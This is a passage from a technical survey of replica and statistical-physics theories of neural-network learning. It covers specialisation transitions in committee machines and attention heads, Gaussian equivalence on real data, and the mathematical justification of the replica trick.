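Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network common in image generation, on small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters, and each was trained with a fixed set of noise draws. As the networks grew, the test loss again fell, rose to a peak and settled above its first minimum. The peak moved to larger networks when they increased either the number of images or $m$. It occurred roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of pixels to predict, which is about 17 million for 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels with 8 noise draws each. They do not expect this match to hold in general, because a U-Net uses the same weights at many places in an image. Unlike in the theory, the height of the peak also depended on the number of images.

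Large networks are still the better choice if something prevents them from fitting the training data completely. In the theory, the test loss falls steadily with $N$ when each network has its best ridge penalty. For the U-Nets, stopping training at the lowest test loss had the same effect, and a large network stopped early did better than any smaller one trained to the end. But the quality of the generated images, measured by a standard score, still got worse and then better again as the networks grew, possibly because the best stopping point for the test loss is not the best one for the images.

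## Networks with hidden layers and attention

Most of the students so far had a single layer of trained weights. When a student has hidden units, training must also determine which of them should play the role of which teacher unit. The replica calculation then needs an overlap for every pair of units.

### Committees of hidden units

Take a network with $D$ inputs and $K$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt D}\Big),$$

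where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Training adjusts the $N = KD$ weights of the hidden units and leaves the output weights fixed, here all equal. Physicists call this a committee machine. The teacher has the same form, with random weight vectors $w^*_l$.

If $K$ is fixed and $D$ is large, the calculation goes through almost as it did for the perceptron. The output depends on the input only through $K$ projections, and on a random input the projections of all student and teacher units are jointly Gaussian. The single overlap $R$ becomes a $K\times K$ matrix,

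$$R_{kl} = \frac1D\, w_k\cdot w^*_l.$$

To see how this matrix affects the error, split $\sigma$ into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. If two projections have variance 1 and covariance $\rho$, the covariance of the two units' outputs is $c_1\rho + c_2\rho^2 + c_3\rho^3+\dots$, where $c_1$ is the variance of the linear part, $c_2$ that of the quadratic part, and so on. The covariance between the student's output and the teacher's is therefore

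$$C = \frac1K\sum_{k,l}\big(c_1R_{kl} + c_2R_{kl}^2 + c_3R_{kl}^3+\dots\big).$$

The shares of the variance, rounded, differ a good deal between activation functions:

| Activation | Linear | Quadratic | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| $\tanh(2z)$ | 84% | 0 | 16% |
| $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| $(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$ | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If every student unit resembles every teacher unit equally, with $R_{kl} = r/K$, there are $K^2$ pairs, so the linear part contributes $c_1r$ to $C$, but the quadratic part contributes only $c_2r^2/K$ and the higher parts even less. When $K$ is large, this student has learned only the linear part of the teacher. If instead each student unit aligns with its own teacher unit, so that $R_{kk} = R$ and the other overlaps are zero, then $C = c_1R + c_2R^2+\dots$ and every part contributes.

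The change between these two states is the specialisation transition, which Holm Schwarze, John Hertz and others studied in committee machines in the early 1990s. The linear part depends only on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, which has $D$ components, so the student can learn it from a number of examples proportional to $D$. Specialisation requires a number of examples proportional to $KD$, because the student has to find all the weights.

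The last activation in the table gives an example that one can work out by hand. Let the student be Bayes-optimal, let $K$ be large, and let the labels have noise of variance 0.1. Up to a constant, the free entropy is

$$\max_R\Big\{\tfrac12\big[\log(1-R)+R\big] - \tfrac\alpha2\log(1.1-R^3)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the entropic term of the teacher-student perceptron, and $1-R^3$ is the student's error, excluding label noise. At small loads the maximum is at $R=0$. At $\alpha\approx1.28$ a second maximum, at $R\approx0.86$, overtakes it, and the error drops from 1 to 0.36. But $R=0$ remains a local maximum at every load, because for small $R$ the entropic term falls by about $R^2/4$ while the other term grows only in proportion to $R^3$. A student that starts with no information and improves in small steps will therefore tend to stay unspecialised.

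### Memorising without specialising

Real training minimises a loss rather than sampling from the correct posterior. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues derived learning curves for this case, with general activation functions and losses, in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025). They take $D$ to infinity first, then make $K$ large. Besides replica symmetry, they assume that the diagonal overlaps are all equal, and that the off-diagonal overlaps are all equal and of order $1/K$.

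Their equations have a third kind of solution, which they call memorisation. In this solution, two students trained on the same examples resemble each other unit by unit, but neither resembles the teacher. As in the storage problem, the examples constrain the weights even though the student has not found the rule.

The best weight penalty therefore changes abruptly with the number of examples. With few examples, a large penalty is best because it prevents memorisation. Once there are enough examples for a Bayes-optimal student to specialise, the penalty must be much smaller for the student's units to align with the teacher's, but a penalty that is too small allows memorisation again.

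Pérez Ortiz and colleagues checked the theory on networks with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units, using Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of gradient descent that samples the Gibbs distribution if it runs long enough. Runs that started near the teacher followed the specialised solution. Runs from random weights specialised only at loads beyond the predicted transition. Without label noise, a Bayes-optimal student makes no errors once the load exceeds 1, but plain gradient descent specialised only at about 2.3 with ReLU units and 2.5 with erf units. (Some runs that started at the teacher had errors below the Bayes-optimal value at small loads. This is impossible in equilibrium, and the likely reason is that those runs were too short to move away from their starting point.)

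### Flat minima and test error

A common rule of thumb is that flat minima of the training loss generalise better than sharp ones. If the test loss is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, the shift matters less where the loss is flat. But flatness is awkward to measure, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes the curvature of the loss without changing the network's output.

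Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, tested the rule in a model where both flatness and test error can be calculated. In a tree committee machine, each hidden unit receives its own group of inputs, so each student unit corresponds to a known teacher unit. They used erf units with fixed output weights, which rules out the rescaling trick.

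They used replicas first to find the overlaps of typical minimisers of the loss, and then to find the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at those minimisers. The second calculation starts from the logarithm of a determinant, as Kac's calculation for vibrating chains did. They then asked whether the curvature falls along with the test error as the training set grows.

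When the labels are real numbers, the largest and average eigenvalues both track the test error, but the smallest does so only if there are fewer examples than weights. When the labels are $\pm1$, all three track the test error only if the weights greatly outnumber the examples. At larger ratios of examples to weights, the loss can even become sharper as the error falls. So flatness is not a reliable guide to test error even in this simple network. However, the comparison is between training sets of different sizes, so it does not directly test algorithms that look for the flattest minimum of a single loss.

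The two tasks also differ in their replica solutions. With real-valued labels, a replica-symmetric solution described every case, although the loss is not convex and replica symmetry was therefore not guaranteed. With $\pm1$ labels and a small weight penalty, full RSB occurs over a range of intermediate loads, and Annesi and colleagues approximated it with one-step RSB. Gradient descent on networks with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units agreed with the predictions, including in this range.

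### When the hidden layer is as wide as the input

All these results are for hidden layers much narrower than the input. The usual calculation breaks down if $K$ is proportional to $D$, because Laplace's method needs a fixed number of overlaps. For example, a network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units has 11,250 weights, and the overlap matrix between student and teacher alone has 5,625 entries. Both numbers grow as $D^2$.

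The small overlaps also matter. Two unrelated weight vectors have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt D$. Squaring this, summing over the $K^2$ pairs and dividing by $K$ gives $K/D$, which is negligible in a narrow network but 0.5 in this example. The quadratic part of $C$ therefore depends on thousands of small overlaps. The same sum with cubes is at most about $K/D^{3/2}$, which vanishes for large $D$.

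Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, used this difference to analyse networks with one hidden layer trained on the order of $D^2$ examples, about as many as there are weights. Their first version had separate formulas for the unspecialised and specialised states. Nine months later, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gave a single formula for both and extended the theory to more layers. The student is Bayes-optimal in both papers.

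Let the output weights $v_k$ now vary from unit to unit, with mean 0 and mean square 1. For one hidden layer, the covariance reduces to

$$C = c_1 + c_2R_S + \mathbb{E}_v\Big[v^2\big(c_3R(v)^3 + c_4R(v)^4+\dots\big)\Big].$$

The linear part is known exactly, because $D^2$ examples are far more than its $D$ unknowns require. In the higher parts, only matched pairs of units count, and $R(v)$ is their overlap when the output weight is $v$. The quadratic part depends on the weights only through the $D\times D$ matrix

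$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,w_kw_k^{\mathsf T},$$

and $R_S$ is the normalised overlap between the student's $S$ and the teacher's.

### An integral over rotations

The difficult step is computing the entropic term, which measures how many weight settings have a given $R_S$. Ordinary overlaps lead to Gaussian integrals because they are quadratic in the weights. $R_S$ contains products of four weights, so the integrals are no longer Gaussian.

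Barbier and colleagues therefore integrate over the matrix $S$ instead of the weights. They replace its true distribution, given the overlaps $R(v)$, with a simpler one. The simpler distribution is that of a matrix $S$ built from Gaussian weights, adjusted so that the average overlap between replicas is correct. A symmetric matrix consists of eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and when the weights are Gaussian every rotation of the eigenvectors is equally likely. The remaining task is to average over rotations $O$:

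$$\int dO\;\exp\Big\{\frac D2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[OAO^{\mathsf T}B\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber (HCIZ) integral, which physicists know from the theory of random matrices. It depends only on the eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$. For most matrices it is intractable even when $D$ is large, but here it belongs to a problem with a known solution, which is to estimate $S$ from a noisy copy $\sqrt r\,S + \text{noise}$. The smallest possible error is

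$$\frac1r\left[1-\frac{4\pi^2}{3}\int\rho_r(y)^3\,dy\right],$$

where $\rho_r$ is the density of the noisy matrix's eigenvalues. We can check this formula in a simple case. If $S$ were itself a matrix of Gaussian noise, $\rho_r$ would be a semicircle and the formula would give $1/(1+r)$, the same as for estimating a single Gaussian number.

Apart from the usual replica steps, the theory relies on these approximations:

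- On a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of several students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian.
- Each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit, and all other overlaps matter only in the quadratic part.
- The simplified distribution of $S$ gives the correct entropy.
- The overlaps are self-averaging and replica-symmetric, which is well supported for a Bayes-optimal student.

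Barbier and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on networks with 300 inputs and 150 hidden units. The moment-generating function of the outputs differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average. They conjecture that the theory is exact for one hidden layer without a quadratic part, and have a partial proof.

Barbier and colleagues are less sure when $\sigma$ has a quadratic part, and there is one known problem. Suppose that $\sigma(z) = z^2$, the weights are Gaussian and the output weights are all equal. Rotating the hidden units' weight vectors into mixtures of one another then changes neither $S$ nor any output. The student therefore cannot identify individual units, and a rigorous result by other researchers confirms that it does not specialise. Yet Barbier and colleagues' numerical solution of their equations specialises if $K$ is smaller than about $D$. The resulting free entropy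 is wrong by at most about 1%, and they cannot tell whether the error comes from the theory or from the numerical solution.

### What the wide student learns

With relatively few examples, the student learns the linear part and as much of the quadratic part as it can. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or $\pm1$. For ReLU units, the linear and quadratic parts together make up 97% of the variance, so the student can do well without specialising. $\tanh(2z)$ has no quadratic part, and as the training set grows, the error stays at 16% of the variance until specialisation begins.

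Units with large output weights specialise first, because they affect the labels most. In one example with 200 inputs, 100 hidden $\tanh$ units and output weights of two sizes, the units with the smaller output weights do not specialise until there are about ten examples per weight.

Barbier and colleagues tested the predicted errors by using Monte Carlo to sample students from the posterior, in networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. The test errors, averaged over ten random teachers and training sets, followed the theory for both ReLU and $\tanh(2z)$. A random features model, which cannot specialise because its first layer is frozen, did worse in both cases, although it had 33,750 trained weights, about three times as many as the network.

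These Monte Carlo runs started at the teacher's weights. When the output weights have only a few possible values, runs that start from random weights get stuck at the error of the universal phase, and the time they need to escape grows exponentially with $D$. Adam, a standard training algorithm, behaves similarly. When the output weights are Gaussian, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialisation is hard to reach.

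With ReLU units, Adam stops at twice the universal error, possibly because its solution behaves like a single sample from the posterior. By the Nishimori identity, such a sample has twice the error of the posterior mean, and the average of $s$ samples has $(s+1)/s$ times the posterior mean's error. When Barbier and colleagues gave the student 500 hidden units to learn a teacher with 100, Adam reached the error predicted for an average of five samples, which is 1.2 times the universal error. The larger student seems to act like five smaller ones whose predictions are averaged, but it still did not specialise.

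### More layers

Each further layer adds overlaps. With two hidden layers, the student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix, so the product needs an overlap of its own and another integral over rotations. The number of such products grows quickly with depth. For three or more layers, Barbier and colleagues avoid them by choosing an activation function with neither a linear nor a quadratic part. If all the output weights are equal, one overlap per layer is then enough. With $g(x) = c_3x^3 + c_4x^4+\dots$, two layers give

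$$C = g\big(R_2\,g(R_1)\big),$$

and each additional layer adds another level of nesting.

This formula shows why deep teachers are hard to learn. Let $g(x) = x^3$, and suppose the student has an overlap of 0.9 with the teacher in every layer. Then $C$ is 0.73 with one layer and 0.28 with two, where 1 would be perfect. In the full solution, deeper teachers need more examples per layer before specialisation begins.

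The equations also predict that the second layer can specialise only if the first has done so, because the second layer's overlap appears in $C$ only multiplied by a function of the first layer's overlap. In a $\tanh$ network with 200 inputs, 100 units in each of two layers and Gaussian output weights, the first layer specialises first, and the second follows at a total of around 112,000 examples, or 3.7 per weight. If the output weights are all equal, the second layer's transition is sudden. Monte Carlo runs that started at the teacher confirmed these patterns. The tests with three layers used only 30 to 50 inputs, because in larger networks the sampler did not move away from its starting point.

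### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention head assigns a weight to each token and passes on the weighted average. A layer has several heads, which often serve different functions after training. Some, for example, link grammatically related words.

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) asked how much data this takes. They trained a small version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, from scratch on data sets of different sizes. They measured how often the best head's strongest attention links a word to the word it grammatically depends on. This score rose sharply over a limited range of data-set sizes, and the error in predicting missing words changed abruptly over the same range.

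Their solvable model has $P$ sequences of $L$ tokens, each a vector of $D$ Gaussian numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal, and the student has to return that token. The signal is a combination of a few hidden directions, with new coefficients for every sequence. Each of $H$ heads has one trainable vector $k_h$, so there are $N = HD$ weights. It gives token $X_\ell$ the score $k_h\cdot X_\ell/\sqrt D$ and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output averages over the heads. If the average weight on token $\ell$ is $a_\ell$ and the correct token is number 1, the error is

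$$\frac12\Big[(1-a_1)^2+\sum_{\ell\ge2}a_\ell^2\Big].$$

With ten tokens and equal weights, this is 0.45. If one of two heads puts all its weight on the correct token and the other spreads its weight evenly over the remaining nine, it is 0.14.

The order parameters are the overlaps of the heads with the hidden directions and with each other. Catteau and colleagues assume replica symmetry, which nobody has proved for this non-convex loss.

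One version of the task has two directions. The first has a constant coefficient, while the second has a coefficient whose sign varies randomly from sequence to sequence. Both heads can use the first direction. A single head gains nothing from aligning with the second, because this would raise the correct token's score in half of the sequences and lower it in the other half. Two heads can use the second direction by aligning with it in opposite senses, so that one of them scores the correct token highly whichever sign occurs. The theory predicts that the heads are identical below a threshold load and gradually separate above it.

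With a weak weight penalty, there is an intermediate phase where the heads differ from each other but neither has learned the flipping direction. They only fit the noise in the training set, much like the memorising committee machines. So a difference in which tokens two heads attend to is not by itself evidence that they have learned different features.

In another version, all the coefficients vary around zero, and the heads recover the directions one at a time, strongest first, each at its own threshold. Before the first threshold, the test error rises as the training set grows, because the heads fit only noise. Training from random weights with $D$ between 2,000 and 6,000 reached the predicted solutions in both versions, so specialisation was not hard to find here.

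Catteau and colleagues also connect data-set size to training time. In online learning each step uses fresh sequences, so a longer run also means more data. For the first direction that the heads recover, the threshold load relative to the penalty and the suitably rescaled time until specialisation are both inversely proportional to the same curvature of the loss at zero weights. A sudden drop in the loss during training may therefore happen because the network has now trained on enough data. They derived this link only for strong penalties and very small initial weights. The comparison with BERT is qualitative, since a finite network cannot have a true phase transition and nobody has worked out which ratio corresponds to the load in BERT.

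### From solvable models to trained networks

These models leave out much of what happens in a large trained network. The teacher is usually a random network of the same form as the student, or a few random directions. The inputs are mostly independent Gaussian numbers, without the structure of images or language. The theory describes the typical weights at equilibrium, or the minimum of the loss, but not the path that training takes.

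Barbier and colleagues defend the random teacher by arguing that neural networks can approximate very general functions, and that the Bayes-optimal error is a lower limit for any student on the same data. They also argue that having about as many examples as weights is realistic. Language models are trained most efficiently when their parameters and training tokens increase in equal proportion, and transformers contain layers of the kind they study. The analogy is loose because successive tokens of a text are not independent examples of one fixed function.

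The equilibrium equations also have non-optimal solutions, which can predict where training gets stuck. This strengthens the case for studying equilibrium. For networks with one hidden layer, these solutions gave the errors at which Adam stopped. For two hidden layers, they matched training only partly. Monte Carlo runs from random weights stopped at a predicted state in which only the first layer had specialised, but Adam stopped before either layer had specialised, and Barbier and colleagues do not know why.

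## Gaussian inputs and real data

The assumption of independent Gaussian inputs is probably the one that most limits how far the results so far apply in practice. The replica calculation uses it in one step, the average over a single example $x$. This average depends on $x$ only through the projections $\lambda_a = w^a\cdot x/\sqrt N$ for student $a$ and $\nu = w^*\cdot x/\sqrt N$ for the teacher.

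The calculation requires these few projections to be jointly Gaussian, but not the inputs themselves. Each projection is a sum of many small terms, so it is nearly Gaussian even for non-Gaussian inputs such as the $\pm1$ inputs of the storage problem. The calculation also works for correlated inputs. If their covariance matrix is $\Omega$, the covariance of two projections changes from $w^a\cdot w^b/N$ to $w^a\cdot\Omega w^b/N$, and the eigenvalues of $\Omega$ appear in the final equations.

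Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, give two examples where this fails. In the first, each input component is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is zero when $\lambda=\pm1$. A student that puts all its weight on one component always has $\lambda=\pm1$, so its training loss is zero for any number of examples. With Gaussian inputs, no student can reach zero training loss once there are enough examples per weight. In the second, each input has a single non-zero component, $\pm\sqrt N$ at a random position, and the weights are $\pm1$. Every student then has $|\lambda|=1$ on every example, whereas with Gaussian inputs the average of $|\lambda|$ is about 0.80 for a typical student.

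Saeed and Montanari call the set of weight vectors with nearly Gaussian projections the domain of Gaussianity. If the input components are independent, it contains the vectors in which no single weight is large compared with the vector's length. They proved that if the student's weights stay in this domain, the lowest training loss depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance. Physicists and mathematicians call this universality. The theorem allows non-convex losses, but it requires $N$ and $P$ to grow in proportion and the projections to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The result for the test error requires further conditions, such as a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty.

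The proof is difficult because training changes the distribution of the projections. For example, when a perceptron is trained to a margin $\kappa$, every training example has a stability of at least $\kappa$, so the stabilities are not Gaussian even if the inputs are. Saeed and Montanari therefore gradually turn the original inputs into Gaussian ones and bound how much the lowest loss changes in the process. The replica calculation avoids the problem by averaging over the data before integrating over the weights.

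### A linear part plus noise

The same idea makes the random features model solvable. The split of each hidden unit's output into a linear part and noise, which explained that model's two peaks, is called the Gaussian equivalence principle. It replaces the output $h(\theta_i\cdot x/\sqrt D)$ of unit $i$, in a network with $D$ inputs, by

$$\mu_0+\mu_1\frac{\theta_i\cdot x}{\sqrt D}+\mu_\star z_i,$$

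where $z_i$ is standard Gaussian noise, independent for every unit and every example. With $z$ a standard Gaussian variable, the coefficients are

$$\mu_0=\mathbb{E}\,h(z),\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb{E}\,[z\,h(z)],\qquad \mu_\star^2=\mathbb{E}\,h(z)^2-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2.$$

For a ReLU, $\mu_0=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, $\mu_1=1/2$, and $\mathbb{E}\,h(z)^2=1/2$. This leaves $\mu_\star^2\approx0.09$, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.30.

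This choice matches the mean and, for large systems, the covariance of the true outputs. Two random hidden units have an overlap $\rho$ of about $1/\sqrt D$. Their linear parts have covariance $\mu_1^2\rho$, while their quadratic parts have covariance proportional to $\rho^2$, or about $1/D$. When the number of units is proportional to $D$, the quadratic covariance is too small to matter, and the nonlinear parts act like independent noise.

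Several papers had used the principle as a conjecture before Hu and Lu (2020) proved it in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*. They replaced the training examples one at a time with their Gaussian counterparts and bounded the effect of each swap. Their theorem covers smooth convex losses with a strongly convex penalty, a random Gaussian first layer, and numbers of inputs, units and examples that grow in proportion. It also requires an odd activation function, which excludes the ReLU, but the equivalence held for a ReLU in simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples. Saeed and Montanari later extended the result to non-convex losses. However, Hu and Lu's theorem assumes that $x$ itself is Gaussian, so it does not directly apply to images.

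### Predicting learning curves for images

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, solved a model in which teacher and student use different features of the same input, with arbitrary covariances. They used replicas to derive a formula for the learning curves, and also proved it for convex losses. Then they measured the covariances on real images and put them into the formula. For ridge regression, the formula requires only the covariance matrix of the student's features, the average product of each feature with the label, and the mean square of the labels. It doesn't require knowing the teacher, because every linear teacher that reproduces the labels gives the same prediction.

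One test was to classify the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST as odd or even, using raw pixels, random features or a standard image transform. Another was to classify the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set, as garments worn above or below the waist, using features from a trained three-layer network without its last layer. The predictions closely matched the average of ten runs, including the double-descent peak. They deviated from the measurements only when the training set approached the size of the full data set.

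Canatar and colleagues tested their kernel formula in a similar way. They computed the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on the whole data set, training and test images together. For the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network, the eigenvalues were almost the same for telling 0s from 1s as for telling 8s from 9s. But the 0-versus-1 target had more of its power in the leading eigenfunctions, and its error fell faster, as predicted. With a Gaussian kernel, the theory also matched the error curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they added label noise of variance 0.5, the theory predicted the resulting peak in the error.

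Both groups used statistics of the complete labelled data set to predict what happens with part of it. That is a good test of whether covariances are enough, but it is less useful to someone who has only a small sample and wants to know what they would gain from more data.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, needed less information. They obtain the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from the covariance matrix of the pixels. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along principal direction $i$, and $z_i$ the coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in the $z_i$, and the eigenvalues are products of the matching $\gamma_i$, times a coefficient $c_k$ that depends on the kernel and the degree $k$. For example,

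$$z_1z_2 \;\text{ has eigenvalue }\; c_2\gamma_1\gamma_2,\qquad \frac{z_1^2-1}{\sqrt2}\;\text{ has eigenvalue }\; c_2\gamma_1^2.$$

If $\gamma_2$ is a tenth of $\gamma_1$, the student needs very roughly ten times as many examples to learn the first function as to learn the second.

Karkada and colleagues proved this for Gaussian data in two limits, including that of a very wide Gaussian kernel. They then used it to predict learning curves on ImageNet, on photographs of house numbers, and on CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They still needed labels to decompose the target into polynomials, but they did not have to build a kernel matrix. The approximation was worse for MNIST and worse still for tables of measurements, because the coordinates of these simpler data are less Gaussian. The approximation also predicted the order in which three-layer networks with trained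 hidden layers learned different polynomials, on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m. The training time for each polynomial was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of its predicted eigenvalue.

*Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models* takes another approach. It keeps the replicas but postpones the average over the data, so that averages over an actual data set can replace it. So far the method has been applied to linear regression, including on real data sets.

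### When the covariance is not enough

The close matches on real images are all for squared loss and squared test error. When Loureiro and colleagues counted misclassified images in the Fashion-MNIST experiment instead, theory and measurement clearly disagreed. The theory also failed for logistic regression that separated animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. It worked for logistic regression on artificial images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10. On the real images, the student's projections had visibly non-Gaussian tails. But another neural network had labelled the artificial images, so the comparison does not show whether the real images or their labels caused the failure.

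The distribution of the inputs can change the classification error without changing the mean squared error. If the projections of a student and a teacher have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the mean squared difference between them is 0.2, whatever their distribution. If they are jointly Gaussian, their signs disagree on 14% of inputs. If the inputs instead form two clusters along the teacher's direction, so that the teacher's projection $\nu$ is $+0.87$ or $-0.87$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, the variances and the covariance can stay the same. But fewer inputs then lie near the teacher's dividing plane, and the signs disagree on only about 9%.

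The clusters would make no difference if they were separated in a direction that neither teacher nor student used. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, calculated exactly how the answer depends on the alignment between the target's weights and the means and covariances of the clusters. When a single Gaussian fails, a natural replacement is a mixture of Gaussians, one per cluster. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) shows that a mixture gives the right answer in a range of settings, including images from generative networks. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) finds cases in which mixtures also fail, because the error depends on more than the mean and covariance of each class.

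The Gaussian theory can also fail for squared loss. If half of the inputs are zero and the rest are Gaussian with twice the usual variance, the overall covariance is unchanged. With 1.5 examples per weight and noiseless labels, the theory predicts that least squares recovers the teacher exactly. But only 0.75 examples per weight are nonzero, so the minimum-norm student has an error of 0.25. Heavy-tailed inputs can cause the same problem, because a few very large inputs account for much of the covariance but each provides only one equation for the weights.

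If the numbers of examples and hidden units both grow as $D^2$, the small quadratic covariances between units add up, and the student can learn quadratic functions. Wen, Hu and colleagues showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) that Gaussian equivalence can then predict the wrong error if the target depends on only a few directions. A quadratic target that combines all the products $x_ix_j$ with random coefficients is a sum of many small terms, so its values are nearly Gaussian. But a target such as $(G^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $G$ is a single projection of the input, is strongly skewed and never falls below $-0.71$, and a student that has partly learned it also produces skewed outputs.

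Wen and colleagues compared two such targets, which also had cubic parts, in simulations with 50 inputs and 1,250 examples. The Gaussian prediction was the same for both. For the random target, it was correct whether training used squared or hinge loss and whether testing measured squared error or misclassification. For the target with a single direction, it was correct only with squared loss in training and squared error in testing. They propose keeping the non-Gaussian component along the target's direction and replacing everything else by Gaussian variables, and they proved that this gives the correct training and test errors for a broad class of targets and losses. Gaussian equivalence also misses nonlinear effects in the wide networks of Barbier and colleagues, which likewise have on the order of $D^2$ examples.

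Training the first layer also creates special directions. A random hidden unit barely overlaps with the teacher's direction, but after training, many units may overlap with it substantially. Their nonlinear parts then depend on the same projection of the input instead of acting as independent noise. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier equivalence results mostly concern fixed features. For a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, it replaces a non-Gaussian part of each weight update with a Gaussian one that has the same conditional mean and nearly the same second moment. The simplified dynamics reproduce the few quantities that determine the test loss, which is a narrower result than equivalence between the trained features and Gaussian ones.

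### Structured data as a new kind of disorder

Marc Mézard argues in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) that spin-glass theory needs new models of disorder for real data. Most of the theory assumes independent random couplings, and structure can make a problem much harder. Edwards and Anderson's lattice model, for example, still has no exact solution in three dimensions. A theory of learning also needs a probability distribution that can generate new data sets. A single collection of images is too specific for this, and independent Gaussian pixels leave out almost everything that makes an image recognisable.

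Mézard singles out three properties of real data. The first is a low effective dimension. If $P$ points fill a $d$-dimensional space, the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as $P^{-1/d}$, so one can estimate $d$ from the data. MNIST images have 784 pixels but an effective dimension of about 15, and CIFAR-10 images have an effective dimension of about 35. In 15 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 33,000 times as many images, compared with $2^{784}$ times if the images filled the whole pixel space.

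The second is correlation. The large eigenvalues of the covariance matrix often follow a power law, and physicists have linked this to the power-law learning curves of language models. Words in a text are also correlated over long distances, since the word that best predicts the next one may be several pages back. The third is hierarchy. A photograph of a lecture hall contains students, each student has a head, and each head has eyes and a mouth.

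The hidden manifold model was a first attempt to include low dimension. It draws $d$ independent Gaussian numbers $s_r$ and turns them into an input with components

$$x_i=g\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{d}F_{ir}s_r\Big),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function and $F$ a fixed matrix. If the entries of $F$ are well balanced, Gaussian equivalence applies and the usual replica calculation works. Mézard notes that this is also the model's weakness. The inputs lie on a curved surface, but the learner performs just as it would on Gaussian inputs with suitable covariances, so the curvature has no effect of its own.

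A model's hierarchy matters only if the model goes beyond this equivalence. Mézard described the first models of hierarchy as rudimentary, and Karkada and colleagues list several newer ones for images and text. One early result concerns a Hopfield-type network whose stored patterns are linear combinations of features at different scales. This network is equivalent to a layered network in which the first layers analyse small features and later layers combine them into larger ones.

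## When the method is justified

Even with Gaussian inputs, the replica calculation has three unproved steps. It extends a formula from integer $n$ to $n$ near zero, takes the limit $N \to \infty$ before $n \to 0$, and takes a minimum where Laplace's method requires a maximum.

### Different variables with the same averages

Suppose that $\log Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, so that $Z$ has a lognormal distribution and $\mathbb{E}Z^n = e^{n^2/2}$. Now multiply the probability density of $Z$ by $1+\epsilon\sin(2\pi\log z)$, where $\epsilon$ is at most 1 in size. This is still a probability density, and the averages become

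$$\mathbb{E}Z^n = e^{n^2/2}\Big[1+\epsilon\,e^{-2\pi^2}\sin(2\pi n)\Big].$$

The sine vanishes at every whole $n$, so the new variable has the same $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ as the old one for every whole $n$. But the slope of $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ at $n=0$, which is $\mathbb{E}\log Z$, changes from 0 to $2\pi e^{-2\pi^2}\epsilon$, or about $1.7\times10^{-8}\,\epsilon$. Knowing all the whole-number averages exactly is therefore not enough to determine the average of the logarithm. The statistician Chris Heyde published this example in 1963.

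The difference is tiny here. If $\log Z$ has variance $v$ instead of 1, the same construction gives $2\pi e^{-2\pi^2/v}\epsilon$, which never exceeds $2\pi$. The free entropy is divided by $N$, so this ambiguity vanishes for large systems, but others need not. *Another Critique of the Replica Trick* (Zirnbauer, 1999) points out that one can add $c/\Gamma(-n)$ to any continuation, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $c$ is any constant. This term is zero at every whole $n$ but shifts the answer by an arbitrary amount.

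The moments of the lognormal distribution grow so fast that they don't determine it. Torsten Carleman proved that the moments of a positive variable determine its distribution if the sum of $(\mathbb{E}Z^n)^{-1/(2n)}$ over all positive integers $n$ is infinite. For the lognormal, the terms are $e^{-n/4}$ and the sum is only about 3.5. *Extensions of Positive Definite Functions* (2015) contrasts the lognormal with the gamma distribution, whose moments grow more slowly and do determine it.

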